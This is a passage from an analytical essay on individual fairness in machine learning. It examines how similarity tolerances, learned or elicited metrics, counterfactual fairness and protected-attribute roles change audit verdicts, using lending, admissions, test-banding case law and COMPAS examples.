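|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity based on unadjusted attributes | Equal calibration |
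| Unjust social structures | Similarity adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

In his example, a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college can require parity, or it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. Either way, an applicant from the second group may lose a place to someone with a lower raw score. Similarity based on raw scores conflicts with parity, while similarity based on adjusted scores conflicts with calibration, so individual and group fairness can each be used to argue for or against adjusting for adversity.

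The earthmover theorem supports this last step. If B is A shifted down by 10 and the metric adds 10 to every income in B, the distance between the groups is zero, and every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition also satisfies parity. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses the same idea, transforming the data to represent an imagined world in which protected attributes have no unfair effects and individual and group fairness no longer conflict.

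The strongest objection is that a lender has to decide about applicants in this world. Suppose it has one loan left and must choose between an applicant from A with an income of 56 and an applicant from B with an income of 50. Comparing their unadjusted incomes favours the first, and adjusting for group by 10 favours the second. Binns explains what the disagreement is about, but the lender still has to refuse one applicant. He accepts that decision-makers can't avoid contestable assumptions, and adds that people may rightly question whether a lender or college should have the power to make them. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about COMPAS. They quote an analysis according to which the choice between common and separate cut-offs requires "discretionary value-based political choices".

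The two columns of the table also match exactly only if the whole difference has a single cause. Suppose the lender decides that injustice explains 6 of the 10 points between A and B. It adds 6 to incomes in B, which leaves an earthmover distance of 0.04. A rule that satisfies the adjusted metric may still have a gap of four points, while full parity would allow none. Binns could reasonably answer that the right group measure is then parity with a permitted gap of four points. But this requires the lender to estimate how many points injustice explains, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the number should be 3 or 8.

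On Binns's account, ε-fairness in its usual form isn't neutral either. It compares raw incomes, so 50 in A always counts the same as 50 in B. A lender who treats 50 in B like 60 in A, believing that they reflect the same ability to repay, will fail the test at every tolerance.

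## How large a difference counts as slight

Even if everyone agrees to compare raw incomes and ignore group, they still have to decide how close two incomes must be to count as similar, because the definition doesn't specify a tolerance. For the lender with a cut-off of 50, raising the tolerance from 0 to 5 increased the share of applicants with a violating partner from zero to 10%, even though the model stayed the same. Whoever picks the tolerance therefore strongly influences whether the lender looks fair.

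### Units and scaling

A tolerance of 5 thousand a year is 25% of an income of 20 thousand and 5% of an income of 100 thousand. A regulator who thinks in percentages might allow a difference of 10% instead. Both rules sound sensible, but they can give opposite results. Under the fixed tolerance, incomes of 20 and 24 thousand are similar and incomes of 90 and 97 thousand are not, while the percentage rule reverses both judgments.

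Researchers often rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and then use one tolerance for all of them. In the Adult data, where ages run from 17 to 90, a tolerance of 0.1 means about seven years. For capital gains it means about $10,000, although more than nine in ten people in the data have no capital gains. The highest recorded gain, $99,999, looks like a code for "very large". Without it, the highest gain is $41,310, and a tolerance of 0.1 would mean about $4,100, less than half as much.

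Other researchers measure each attribute in standard deviations, which makes the tolerance depend on who is in the data. If incomes are twice as spread out among next year's applicants, half a standard deviation covers twice as many dollars. The same model can then fail a test it used to pass, even though a main attraction of ε-fairness is that the result doesn't depend on who applies.

### Separate limits and joint distances

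ε-fairness gives each attribute its own limit. Suppose the lender looks at income and savings, each in thousands with a tolerance of 5, and at years in the current job, with a tolerance of 2. One applicant has an income of 50, savings of 20 and six years in the job. Another has an income of 46, savings of 16 and 4.4 years in the job. Each difference is 80% of its tolerance, so the two count as similar, although the second applicant is worse off in every respect.

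A weighted distance combines the differences before comparing them with a limit. One way to combine them is to divide each difference by its tolerance, add up the squares and take the square root. For these two applicants, the distance is √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.39, so they are not similar if the limit is 1.3. Two other applicants who differ only in income, by 6, are at a distance of 6/5 = 1.2, so they are similar under the joint limit but not under the separate limits.

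| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in income (tolerance 5) | 4 | 6 |
| Difference in savings (tolerance 5) | 4 | 0 |
| Difference in years in job (tolerance 2) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Separate limits | Similar | Not similar |
| Joint distance (limit 1.3) | 1.39, not similar | 1.20, similar |

A joint distance allows a larger difference in income when savings match closely. Separate limits cap each difference regardless of the others, so many small differences can add up. The two approaches differ more as the number of attributes grows. If the differences among pairs within the separate limits are spread evenly and independently, a joint limit of 1 would accept about 52% of those pairs with three attributes and about 0.25% with ten.

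Neither rule considers whether the differences point the same way. The Mahalanobis distance can:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′))

Here S is a table of weights with one entry for every pair of attributes. If the attributes are income and savings and all four entries are 1, the formula adds the signed differences in income and savings and takes the absolute value of the sum. Two applicants are then at distance 0 if one has 10 less in income and 10 more in savings, while separate limits of 5 on each attribute would put them well apart. Whoever fills in S decides, perhaps without noticing, whether an extra thousand in savings makes up for a thousand less in income when lending.

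Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, also consider distances computed on a neural network's internal representation of each person. They note that these distances are more flexible but harder to interpret.

### Measurement error and test-score bands

One argument for a particular tolerance is that small recorded differences may not be real. US employers have used this argument in hiring and promotion to group test scores into bands and treat everyone in a band as equally qualified. This often lets them choose more minority candidates than strict rank order would.

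Cascio, Outtz and colleagues described the usual calculation in 1991. It starts from the test's reliability r, roughly the correlation between the scores that the same people get on two equivalent versions. The standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − r), estimates how far a person's score typically falls from the average they would get over many attempts. A difference between two people contains two such errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large. Multiplying by 1.96, for the conventional 95% confidence, gives

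band width = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.91, the band is 8.3 points wide. If the top score is 95, everyone with at least 87 counts as tied for first place. At 90% confidence the band would shrink to 7.0 points, so the width depends on the chosen confidence level as well as on measurement error. A less reliable test widens the band, to 13.9 points at a reliability of 0.75, so more people count as tied.

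Schmidt objected in the same year that all such procedures are logically flawed. A candidate who scores 86 falls outside the band but is only one point behind someone who scores 87, a difference well within the error. If the employer applied its own reasoning to that pair and to each following pair, the band would spread over the whole range of scores and the employer would have to hire at random. This is the chain argument against a strict tolerance, applied to job candidates. Defenders of banding replied that they compare candidates only with the top scorer, who would otherwise get the job. This stops the chain, but it makes the band a rule about when an employer may pass over the top scorer rather than a claim about which candidates are equal.

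Schmidt also pointed out that failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. On the test with a reliability of 0.91, a candidate who scores four points higher than another is actually better about four times in five.

Courts have cared more about why an employer uses bands than about how wide they are. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court approved a San Francisco police promotion system that banded scores and let race count as one factor within a band. Another appeals court, in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), likened banding to a school's switch from number grades to letter grades. It added that an employer who adopted bands to make black candidates' scores seem higher would be adjusting scores by race, which the law forbids. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court likewise said that New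 Haven, having seen its firefighters' exam results, could not lawfully have introduced bands to improve minority candidates' standing.

The same formula could justify a tolerance for income. If the lender's income records have a standard error of 1.8 thousand, the formula gives a tolerance of almost exactly 5 thousand. For an attribute that the lender records exactly, such as age, it gives zero. Yet many people would say that a one-month difference in age shouldn't decide a loan, because a month is irrelevant. A tolerance based on that reason can't be calculated from the standard error, which measures only how accurate the records are.

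### Expert judgement

Dwork and colleagues argue that institutions already use similarity metrics, openly or not. Lenders compare people by credit score, and some colleges combine test scores with grades. The paper mentions AALIM, a cardiology project that finds patients similar to the one a doctor is treating and shows what other doctors concluded about them. AALIM could be a starting point for a fairness metric in medicine, but it doesn't supply the distances that the Lipschitz condition requires.

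Dwork and colleagues expect machine learning to help most with distances between people in the same group. Comparisons across groups, which matter most for detecting discrimination, may need human insight. They imagine a panel of experts who know the right distance between any two people but charge for every answer, and ask how few answers would be enough to estimate every distance to within a constant factor.

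The number of comparisons is a serious obstacle, because 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) therefore assume that experts have judged only some of the pairs, and train a model to predict further similarities. They point out that this is difficult because two people with no recorded similarity may be dissimilar, or nobody may have compared them.

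In papers that check models for ε-fairness, researchers mostly set the tolerances without consulting experts. They tend to pick round numbers, such as five years of age or a tenth of an attribute's range. These are good enough for trying out a tool, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a particular bank is fair or unfair.

### Metrics learned from data

Some researchers derive the metric from the data set. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) averages the features of the people in each protected group, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and removes those directions from the data before measuring distances. Suppose group B averages 10 less in income and 5 less in savings than group A. If one person has 20 less in income and 10 less in savings than another, the distance between them is then 0.

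The metric goes much further than ignoring group membership, because it discounts whatever separates the groups on average. That includes proxies but may also include real differences in the ability to repay. Benussi and colleagues describe a milder version, in which protected attributes get a weight of zero and each other attribute's weight depends on how strongly it correlates with the protected ones.

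*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods that rely on human judgments of who is comparable. FACE starts from sets of people whom someone has already declared comparable, and treats the main ways in which they still differ as irrelevant. EXPLORE starts from pairs labelled comparable or not comparable, and fits a Mahalanobis distance that predicts the labels.

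A learned metric still needs a tolerance, but the tolerance is no longer in familiar units such as dollars or years. Zhao and Ng use a threshold of 5 in most of their experiments, and Benussi and colleagues train networks with a tolerance of 0.2. A refused applicant could not tell from either number whether a neighbour who got the loan counts as similar.

### Asking people

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers many questions about which of two people is closer to a third, and a few about actual distances. Ilvento proves that these answers are enough to approximate the arbiter's metric. The approximation mostly errs by making distances too small, which is safe because smaller distances make the Lipschitz condition stricter. The result is theoretical, involves no real arbiters, and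 requires the comparisons to be free of mistakes.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked 43 undergraduates whether a model should treat pairs of people equally. Each student saw 50 random pairs of COMPAS records, without being told who had reoffended, and got no guidance on what fairness means. For each student, the researchers then looked for the most accurate model that respected the pairs that student had marked "equal". This avoids having to choose a metric or a tolerance, but it produces 43 different standards, which reduce accuracy by different amounts. Each standard also rests on only 50 of the 26 million possible pairs among the roughly 7,200 people in the COMPAS data.

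Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, also do without a human-specified metric. They build a graph that links people who deserve similar outcomes, using human judgements for COMPAS and for a data set on neighbourhood violent crime. They then transform the data so that linked people end up close together, while keeping some of the original similarity. They conclude that the approach is practical.

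Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, also use comparisons but allow for wrong answers. They ask an expert questions of the form "is i more similar to j or k?", which people find easier than estimating a distance. The method assumes that answers become more reliable as the difference between the two distances grows. If the squared distances from i are 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert picks j with probability e²/(e¹ + e²), or 73%. The algorithm first estimates a Mahalanobis distance from all the answers, then improves the estimate step by step.

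No people took part in this study either. Olson and colleagues generated a random "true" metric, simulated the answers, and tested whether the algorithm could recover it. The estimated metric was close to the true one on both artificial and real data sets. They then trained networks to be fair under the estimated metric and measured their fairness under both metrics. The measure compares a model's error on a person with its error on a similar person chosen to make the model do badly, so a value near 1 is good. Across five data sets, the values under the two metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60%.

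These results call for caution for two reasons. First, all ten values were within 1% of 1, but a model that hardly reacts to its inputs would score close to 1 even under a wrong metric. Second, the method may need too many answers. For the artificial data, the simulation covered 120 people and included each possible question with probability one half, so it used more than 400,000 answers. At ten seconds each, an expert would need over 1,100 hours. Olson and colleagues call such questions reasonable to use in practice. That may be true of a single question, but they would have to show that far fewer than 400,000 are enough.

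Asking experts which of two people is closer to a third also doesn't establish how close is close enough. An expert can rank a thousand applicants by their similarity to one person without saying where in the ranking the differences stop being slight. In Olson and colleagues' model, the scale of the metric comes from how often the experts waver, which has little to do with loans.

In *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), ten annotators per community looked at 500 pairs of COMPAS defendants and judged whether a risk assessment system should treat the two similarly. The researchers fitted a distance d to the majority verdicts so that the chance of "similar" is 1/(1 + e^(−5(1 − d))). The chance is 92% at a distance of 0.5, 50% at 1 and 8% at 1.5. With a limit of 1, a difference therefore counts as slight if the majority verdict is at least as likely as not to be "similar".

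In a second study, 30 black and 30 white respondents each saw 200 pairs of defendants from their own community. They judged whether the difference between the two risk scores was acceptable for similar defendants, so their 12,000 answers concern the output slack δ. The instructions described each pair's similarity as confirmed, although it came from the fitted distance. Both defendants in a pair belonged to the same community, so the answers don't cover pairs of one black and one white defendant, which are the pairs ε-fairness is about.

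### How results change with the choice

Benussi and colleagues trained networks without the protected attributes and calculated an upper limit on how far the scores of two similar people could differ. On all four of their data sets, the limit rose as they raised the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.25. At a tolerance of 0.25, the limit could exceed 0.5, enough to put one person above a cut-off of 0.50 and the other below. The true maximum may be lower, so this doesn't prove that such a pair exists.

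Zhao and Ng compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a threshold distance. The gap between the two is the person's inconsistency. They varied the threshold on the Adult data:

| Threshold | Pairs that count as comparable | People with nobody to compare | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 5% | 2.9% | 0.152 |
| 5.60 | 10% | 1.7% | 0.191 |
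| 6.75 | 25% | 0.4% | 0.223 |

Average inconsistency rises by almost half, while accuracy hardly changes. Some of the rise may come from the models themselves, because the threshold also affected how Zhao and Ng trained them.

When a person has nobody to be compared with, the method compares their prediction with itself, so their inconsistency is zero. Zhao and Ng warn that this is not evidence of fairness. In a small data set on heart-attack survival, about a quarter of the people in the test set were isolated in this way at the main threshold. Judged by the average alone, they would seem to be the most fairly treated patients.

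The permitted difference in output can change which method looks fairer. On the Adult dataset, Zhao and Ng found that inconsistency was above 0.005 for 50% of people with a training method called SenSR, and for 55% to 56% with iFlipper, which changes labels in the training data. When they lowered the limit to 0.001, iFlipper looked fairer, with 65.2% to 66.6% of people above the limit compared with 67.4% for SenSR.

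Some auditors avoid a threshold by comparing each person with a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Everyone then has someone to be compared with, but people with unusual attributes get compared with others who are not much like them. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shows that such audits can also be unstable. If everyone's recorded attributes are off by up to r, the distance between two people can change by up to 2r. The gap between a person's last neighbour and the first person outside the neighbourhood can therefore shrink by up to 4r. Unless the gap was larger than that, the neighbours may change, and the audit result may change with them even though the model hasn't. Maity tested this by adding small random errors to three data sets and comparing each person with ten neighbours. Neighbours changed much more often in COMPAS than in Adult or Bank Marketing.

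Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, compared three distance measures in two simulations. A program learned by trial and error which job applicants to hire in one simulation and which card transactions to check for fraud in the other. Bray–Curtis distance divides the total difference between two people by the total of their values. HMOM adds up the numeric differences, plus 1 for every category that doesn't match, and HEOM is meant to be a variant that uses Euclidean distance. In hiring, the choice of distance measure made little difference, except that one of the two fairness measures gave a different result under Bray–Curtis. In fraud detection, Bray–Curtis gave very different results from the other two.

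The agreement between HEOM and HMOM is less informative than it looks, because the two measures are identical as printed. The formula for HEOM takes the square root of each squared difference separately, which just gives the difference back. The paper also uses all three measures in the same fairness formula after converting HEOM and HMOM into similarities, which are 1 for identical people, but leaving Bray–Curtis as a distance, which is 0 for identical people. Two identical people who get identical treatment then contribute the best possible value under HMOM and a much worse one under Bray–Curtis. If the software follows the printed formulas, part of the contrast in fraud detection comes from this reversal. The mix-up supports Cimpean and colleagues' recommendation that the people responsible for a system choose the distance carefully.

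### Does "similar" already assume what is fair?

In "What's Fair about Individual Fairness?" (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't serve as a definition of fairness, and gives four reasons. A system can treat everyone similarly but still unfairly, as the lender that refuses everybody does. Metrics learned from human judgements may reproduce the judges' implicit biases. Deciding who is similar requires moral judgements that the metric was supposed to provide. And for many decisions the relevant values have no common scale, so no metric can weigh them against each other.

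The worry about bias applies to Jung and colleagues' study because the students could see each defendant's race. Asking more people removes individual quirks but not a prejudice that most of them share. Ilvento avoids the problem only by assuming that the arbiter is unbiased.

The objection about a common scale is stronger against joint distances than against separate limits. A Mahalanobis distance requires someone to decide how much a difference in income counts relative to a difference in savings, whereas with separate tolerances they can decide that 5 thousand is a slight difference in income without making that comparison. The drawback of separate tolerances is that small differences add up, as they did for the applicant who was worse off in every respect.

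The legal scholar Peter Westen made an older and more radical version of Fleisher's point about prior moral judgements in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). He argued that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter, and we need a further rule to determine which those are. Westen argued that this rule already determines how to treat each person. If the rule is to lend to everyone with an income of at least 50, two applicants with incomes of 62 both get loans, and adding that they must be treated the same changes nothing.

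Two legal scholars answered him in 1983. Chemerinsky argued that the principle creates a presumption of equal treatment, so anyone who wants to treat people differently has to give a reason. Greenawalt argued that comparisons matter when several ways of treating a person would be acceptable. The lender example shows why this is plausible. The lender could reasonably set its cut-off at 50 or 65, so an applicant from B who scores 62 has no right to a loan. But if the lender approves an applicant from A who scores 62 and refuses the one from B, the applicant from B has a complaint that depends entirely on the comparison.

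Dwork and colleagues' framework fits Greenawalt's reply, because a metric doesn't determine the decisions. In their example, one advertiser looks for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit, and both can satisfy the same metric. ε-fairness is hardly empty either once someone has fixed the tolerances, since any positive tolerance on income stops the lender from using income at all. Westen's argument does apply to choosing the tolerances, because the principle of treating similar people alike doesn't determine whether the tolerance should be 0, 1 or 5.

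Dwork and colleagues accept that the metric will usually be only society's best current approximation, so they want it to be public and open to revision. An applicant can then dispute a stated tolerance instead of guessing at a hidden one. This is much easier when the tolerance is "5 thousand a year" than when it is "0.2 in Mahalanobis distance". Openness to revision also carries a risk, because a lender that may revise its own tolerance can lower it until the model passes. It would be good to copy the rule in *Ricci* and set the tolerance before anyone has seen the results.

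## Which attributes are protected, held fixed or free to vary

In a test on pairs, each attribute has one of three roles: it can differ by any amount, it can differ within a tolerance, or it has to match exactly. Someone has to decide that income gets a tolerance before deciding whether that tolerance should be 1 or 5. Protected attributes can differ by any amount, and an auditor can let other attributes do so too.

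The choice of role can reverse the verdict on an unchanged model. Take the lender that approves incomes of 50 or more and ignores group, and suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100:

| Role of income | Verdict | Applicants with a violating partner |
|---|---|---|
| Must match | Pass | 0% |
| May differ by up to 5 | Fail | 10% |
| Free | Fail | 100% |

If income is free to vary, an applicant with an income of 90 forms a violating pair with anyone from the other group who has an income of 10. For an attribute like income, holding it fixed within a positive tolerance always gives the same verdict as leaving it free. By the chain argument, a model passes at a positive tolerance only if income never affects the outcome, and the same is true when income is free. The two roles differ only in how many violations the auditor counts.

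### Postcodes

Suppose the lender deducts 10 from the income of everyone with a northern postcode before applying its cut-off of 50. Its software has no field for group. People in the north now need an income of 60. Of the 100 applicants in each group, 20 earn at least 50 but less than 60:

| Applicants earning 50 to 60 | In the north, refused | Elsewhere, approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 18 |
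| Group B | 16 | 4 |

The deduction disqualifies 16 people in B from a loan, compared with 2 in A. Like the redlining lender, this lender still passes the attribute-swap test. An applicant from B who lives in the north and earns 56 has an adjusted income of 46, which stays the same if we change B to A.

If the auditor lets the postcode vary, the refused applicant from B forms a violating pair with an applicant from A who also earns 56 but lives in a different postcode. All 40 people in the table belong to a violating pair of this kind, so the lender fails.

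That seems right if the lender penalises the north because of who lives there. But suppose it makes the deduction because homes in the north flood and are worth less as security, and that ten of the 20 people in each group live there. Each group now loses ten loans because of the deduction. The test still finds violating partners for all 40 people, because its result doesn't depend on who lives in the north or why the lender makes the deduction.

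Letting an attribute vary freely has the same effect as adding it to the protected list. If the postcode is free to vary, for example, the decision can't use it at all. At any given income, an applicant from A in the north must get the same outcome as one from B elsewhere, who must get the same outcome as one from A elsewhere. The postcode therefore can't matter within A, and by the same argument it can't matter within B.

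It can help to split the postcode attribute. If the lender records flood risk separately, an auditor can hold flood risk equal and let the rest of the postcode vary. A deduction for flood risk then passes the audit, but one for living in the north fails. However, someone must first identify and measure the legitimate part, and flood risk may itself be higher where one group lives. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues for modelling people's surroundings explicitly. On that view, the effect of living in the north is worth studying in itself, beyond what it reveals about group membership.

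### Leaving the protected attribute out

A lender may defend its model by saying that it does not use race as an input. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this standard "fairness through unawareness". A model that meets it always passes the attribute-swap test, because two people who differ only in race have identical inputs.

It guarantees little else. The lender with a single cut-off never uses group, yet it fails at every positive tolerance. The lender that penalises the north doesn't use group either, and most of the people it turns away for their postcode are in group B.

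Leaving out race can make a model less fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that considers only the colour of the car will overcharge people of that race. If it also considers race, it can correct for the difference in colour preference, and in a linear model an ordinary regression on colour and race does this automatically. But the corrected price depends on race, so it fails the attribute-swap test.

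### What else would have been different

The attribute-swap test compares a woman with an otherwise identical man, who may be unusual or not exist. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The usual approach compares her with men who have similar salaries and balances. In their model, however, gender affects both figures, and as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.

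Counterfactual fairness uses this second kind of comparison. Kusner and colleagues require the decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group, including everything that group membership would have changed. For a person in group a with other attributes x, and for every other group a′ and outcome y:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

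Ŷ is the decision, and U stands for background factors that group membership doesn't affect. A←a′ means we set the group to a′ and recalculate everything that depends on it.

Suppose income equals U in group B and U + 10 in group A, where U is a personal component such as skill. To test the decision on an applicant from A who earns 56, we infer that U is 46, change the group to B and recalculate the income as 46. The lender with a single cut-off of 50 approves the real applicant but would have refused the counterfactual one, so it isn't counterfactually fair. A lender with cut-offs of 55 for A and 45 for B is counterfactually fair because it approves everyone whose U is at least 45. But it refuses an applicant from A who earns 50 and approves one from B who earns the same.

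| | Attribute-swap test | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50 for everyone | Pass | Fail |
| Cut-offs of 55 for A and 45 for B | Fail | Pass |

Counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with the attribute-swap test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while all other attributes stay the same, but this example describes the attribute-swap test. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that if counterfactual fairness held all other attributes constant, it would be indistinguishable from individual fairness.

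Swapping only the protected attribute can give very different results on the same model from also recalculating the attributes it might affect. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data without race, so all three pass the attribute-swap test automatically. The researchers then changed defendants' race from white to black and recalculated the attributes that race might affect, such as prior convictions. Depending on the classifier, between 26.5% and 42.2% of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend switched.

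Counterfactual fairness usually makes predictions somewhat less accurate, because the model can use only information that group membership doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of law students, and a model that left out race and sex had a typical error of 0.894. Their two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Some less strict versions of the criterion let a model use particular effects of the protected attribute that someone has judged legitimate.

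Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) show in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that a counterfactually fair rule also satisfies parity. In the income example, if U is spread evenly from 0 to 90 in both groups, the lender with separate cut-offs approves half of each. Silva (2024) replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the two are not equivalent, since a rule can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, a lender could approve people from A who earn at least 55 and people from B who earn at most 45. It would approve half of each group, but an approved applicant from A who earns 70 would have earned 60 as a member of B and been refused.

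### Can anyone know the counterfactual?

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind a counterfactual are generally impossible to test, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Suppose again that incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 100 in A and from 0 to 90 in B. Subtracting 10 from every income in A produces the incomes in B, but so does subtracting every income in A from 100. For an applicant from A with an income of 96, the first equation gives a counterfactual income of 86 and the second gives 4. The second equation is absurd, but it fits the incomes equally well, and under it the lender that favours low earners in B would be counterfactually fair.

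People often disagree about which attributes affect which, and with ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal diagrams. An auditor can reach very different conclusions depending on the assumptions chosen. Valério and colleagues used an algorithm to infer diagrams from 100 resamples of an artificial data set, then tested the same three classifiers under different assumptions. When they assumed only that the protected attribute came before the other two variables, 58% to 60% of negative predictions switched on average. When they ruled out any direct effect on one of those variables, fewer than 1% switched. With no assumptions, the average was about 21%, but plausible values ranged from 0% to a maximum of between 60% and 70%.

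Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no true causal model to discover and treat the model as a view that the people involved have agreed on. This makes the assumptions open to debate, but a lender and a rejected applicant may well not agree on a model. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) similarly point out in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that someone first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider.

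A more basic objection is that race and sex can't be causes in the required sense. In one version, summarised in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), only something an experimenter could assign to a person counts as a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give a different reason, comparing sex with being Catholic. Accepting the Pope's authority is part of what being Catholic means, so it is neither a cause nor an effect of being Catholic.

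In graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A standard causal diagram treats choice of department as an effect of sex and assumes the two can be changed separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex can't be changed on its own, because the association of fields such as mathematics with men is part of its social meaning.

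Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, some of which experimenters can make. In one experiment, researchers sent out CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed answer in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They treat race as a summary of more specific attributes, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet, so changing race means changing some of those attributes. This allows for causal claims about race, but people still have to decide which attributes belong to it, and different decisions lead to different verdicts on discrimination. For example, counting a person's neighbourhood as part of their race in effect allows their postcode to vary when their race is changed.

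The attribute-swap test avoids this dispute because it only requires changing an entry on a form and running the model again. For the same reason, passing the test doesn't show how the applicant would have fared as a member of another group.

### People who do not exist

Changing one entry can also produce an impossible person, such as a woman in the Adult data whose relationship is "husband". Verification tools usually allow such combinations because they check only that each attribute is within its range. Biswas and Rajan divide the Adult input domain into 16,000 parts. The part they use as an example contains about 176 billion combinations, which is millions of times the number of records in the data set.

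The violating pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week comes from this part. Their other attributes may also be unrealistic. The Adult dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number, and the check varies the two independently. If the category codes are in alphabetical order, as is common, both people have a bachelor's degree in one column and a master's in the other, and at least one is recorded as both female and a husband.

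The case for counting such pairs is that a proof covering every input holds no matter who applies next year. If developers can dismiss pairs as unrealistic, they have a motive to dismiss inconvenient ones, and people with unusual combinations of attributes lose their protection. The case against is that a decision about a person who can't exist harms no one. The model has seen no similar examples in training, so its output for such a person is largely arbitrary, and retraining it to fix these cases could make it less accurate for real applicants. These objections are convincing for records that contradict themselves but much weaker for people who are merely rare, since an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week could well exist.

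Targeted fairness can exclude some cases by setting a lower and an upper limit for each attribute. These limits can exclude everyone over 80, but they can't exclude only the records that list someone as both female and a husband, because each value is acceptable on its own. Excluding those records requires a rule that links the two attributes, which the solver Fairify uses can handle.

Requiring relationship to match can create a loophole. Suppose a lender approves every husband and refuses every wife. If only men can be husbands and only women can be wives, the auditor cannot compare a husband or wife with anyone of the other sex. The lender passes, even though it favors married men over married women. *Fairness Invariants* closes this loophole by changing sex and relationship together.

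### Several protected attributes at once

Suppose a lender approves only men from group A, and an auditor examines its refusal of a woman from group B. The lender would also refuse a man from B or a woman from A, so changing only her sex or only her group leaves the decision the same. The auditor detects the discrimination only by changing both at once. With two sexes and five racial categories, as in the Adult dataset, each person has nine alternatives, and changing one attribute at a time tests only five.

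A check of the whole input domain would also find the problem by starting from a man from A and changing only his sex. If no single change affects the outcome anywhere in the domain, no combination of changes can, because the auditor can make the changes one at a time. This holds only if every intermediate person is in the domain and outcomes must match exactly, since any tolerance would add up from one change to the next.

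Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two legal concepts. Multiple discrimination means that a non-white woman is treated worse as a woman and, separately, as a non-white person. Intersectional discrimination means that she is treated worse specifically as a non-white woman. They write that the law recognises only multiple discrimination, and their experiments support legal scholars' concern that tests for it miss intersectional discrimination.

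### Attributes that are protected in only some decisions

Biswas and Rajan treat age as protected in the Bank Marketing data, but also use it as an example of an attribute with a tolerance. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) protects age in German Credit. In a heart disease data set, it protects sex and treats age as an ordinary input, which is reasonable because a doctor who ignored a patient's age would make worse diagnoses.

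Some rules don't fit any of the three roles. US credit rules let a statistically sound scoring system use age, but forbid it from counting age against applicants aged 62 or over. ε-fairness can't express this because it prohibits a difference in outcome regardless of which person benefits.

Wasif and colleagues describe a method that lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. It explicitly divides attributes into those that stay fixed when the protected attribute changes, those that may change with it, and proxies that the model shouldn't rely on. They call this division a normative policy choice, and want a named group, including at least one representative of the people affected, to make it and record the reasons in a "policy card". Individuals could appeal, and the group would review its choices regularly, for example every quarter.

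In the experiments, though, the researchers assigned the roles using a statistical score of how strongly each attribute depended on the protected one. The top 60% of attributes could change, and half of those counted as proxies. The researchers chose such percentages based on the model's performance on validation data, which is a poor substitute for deciding what is fair.

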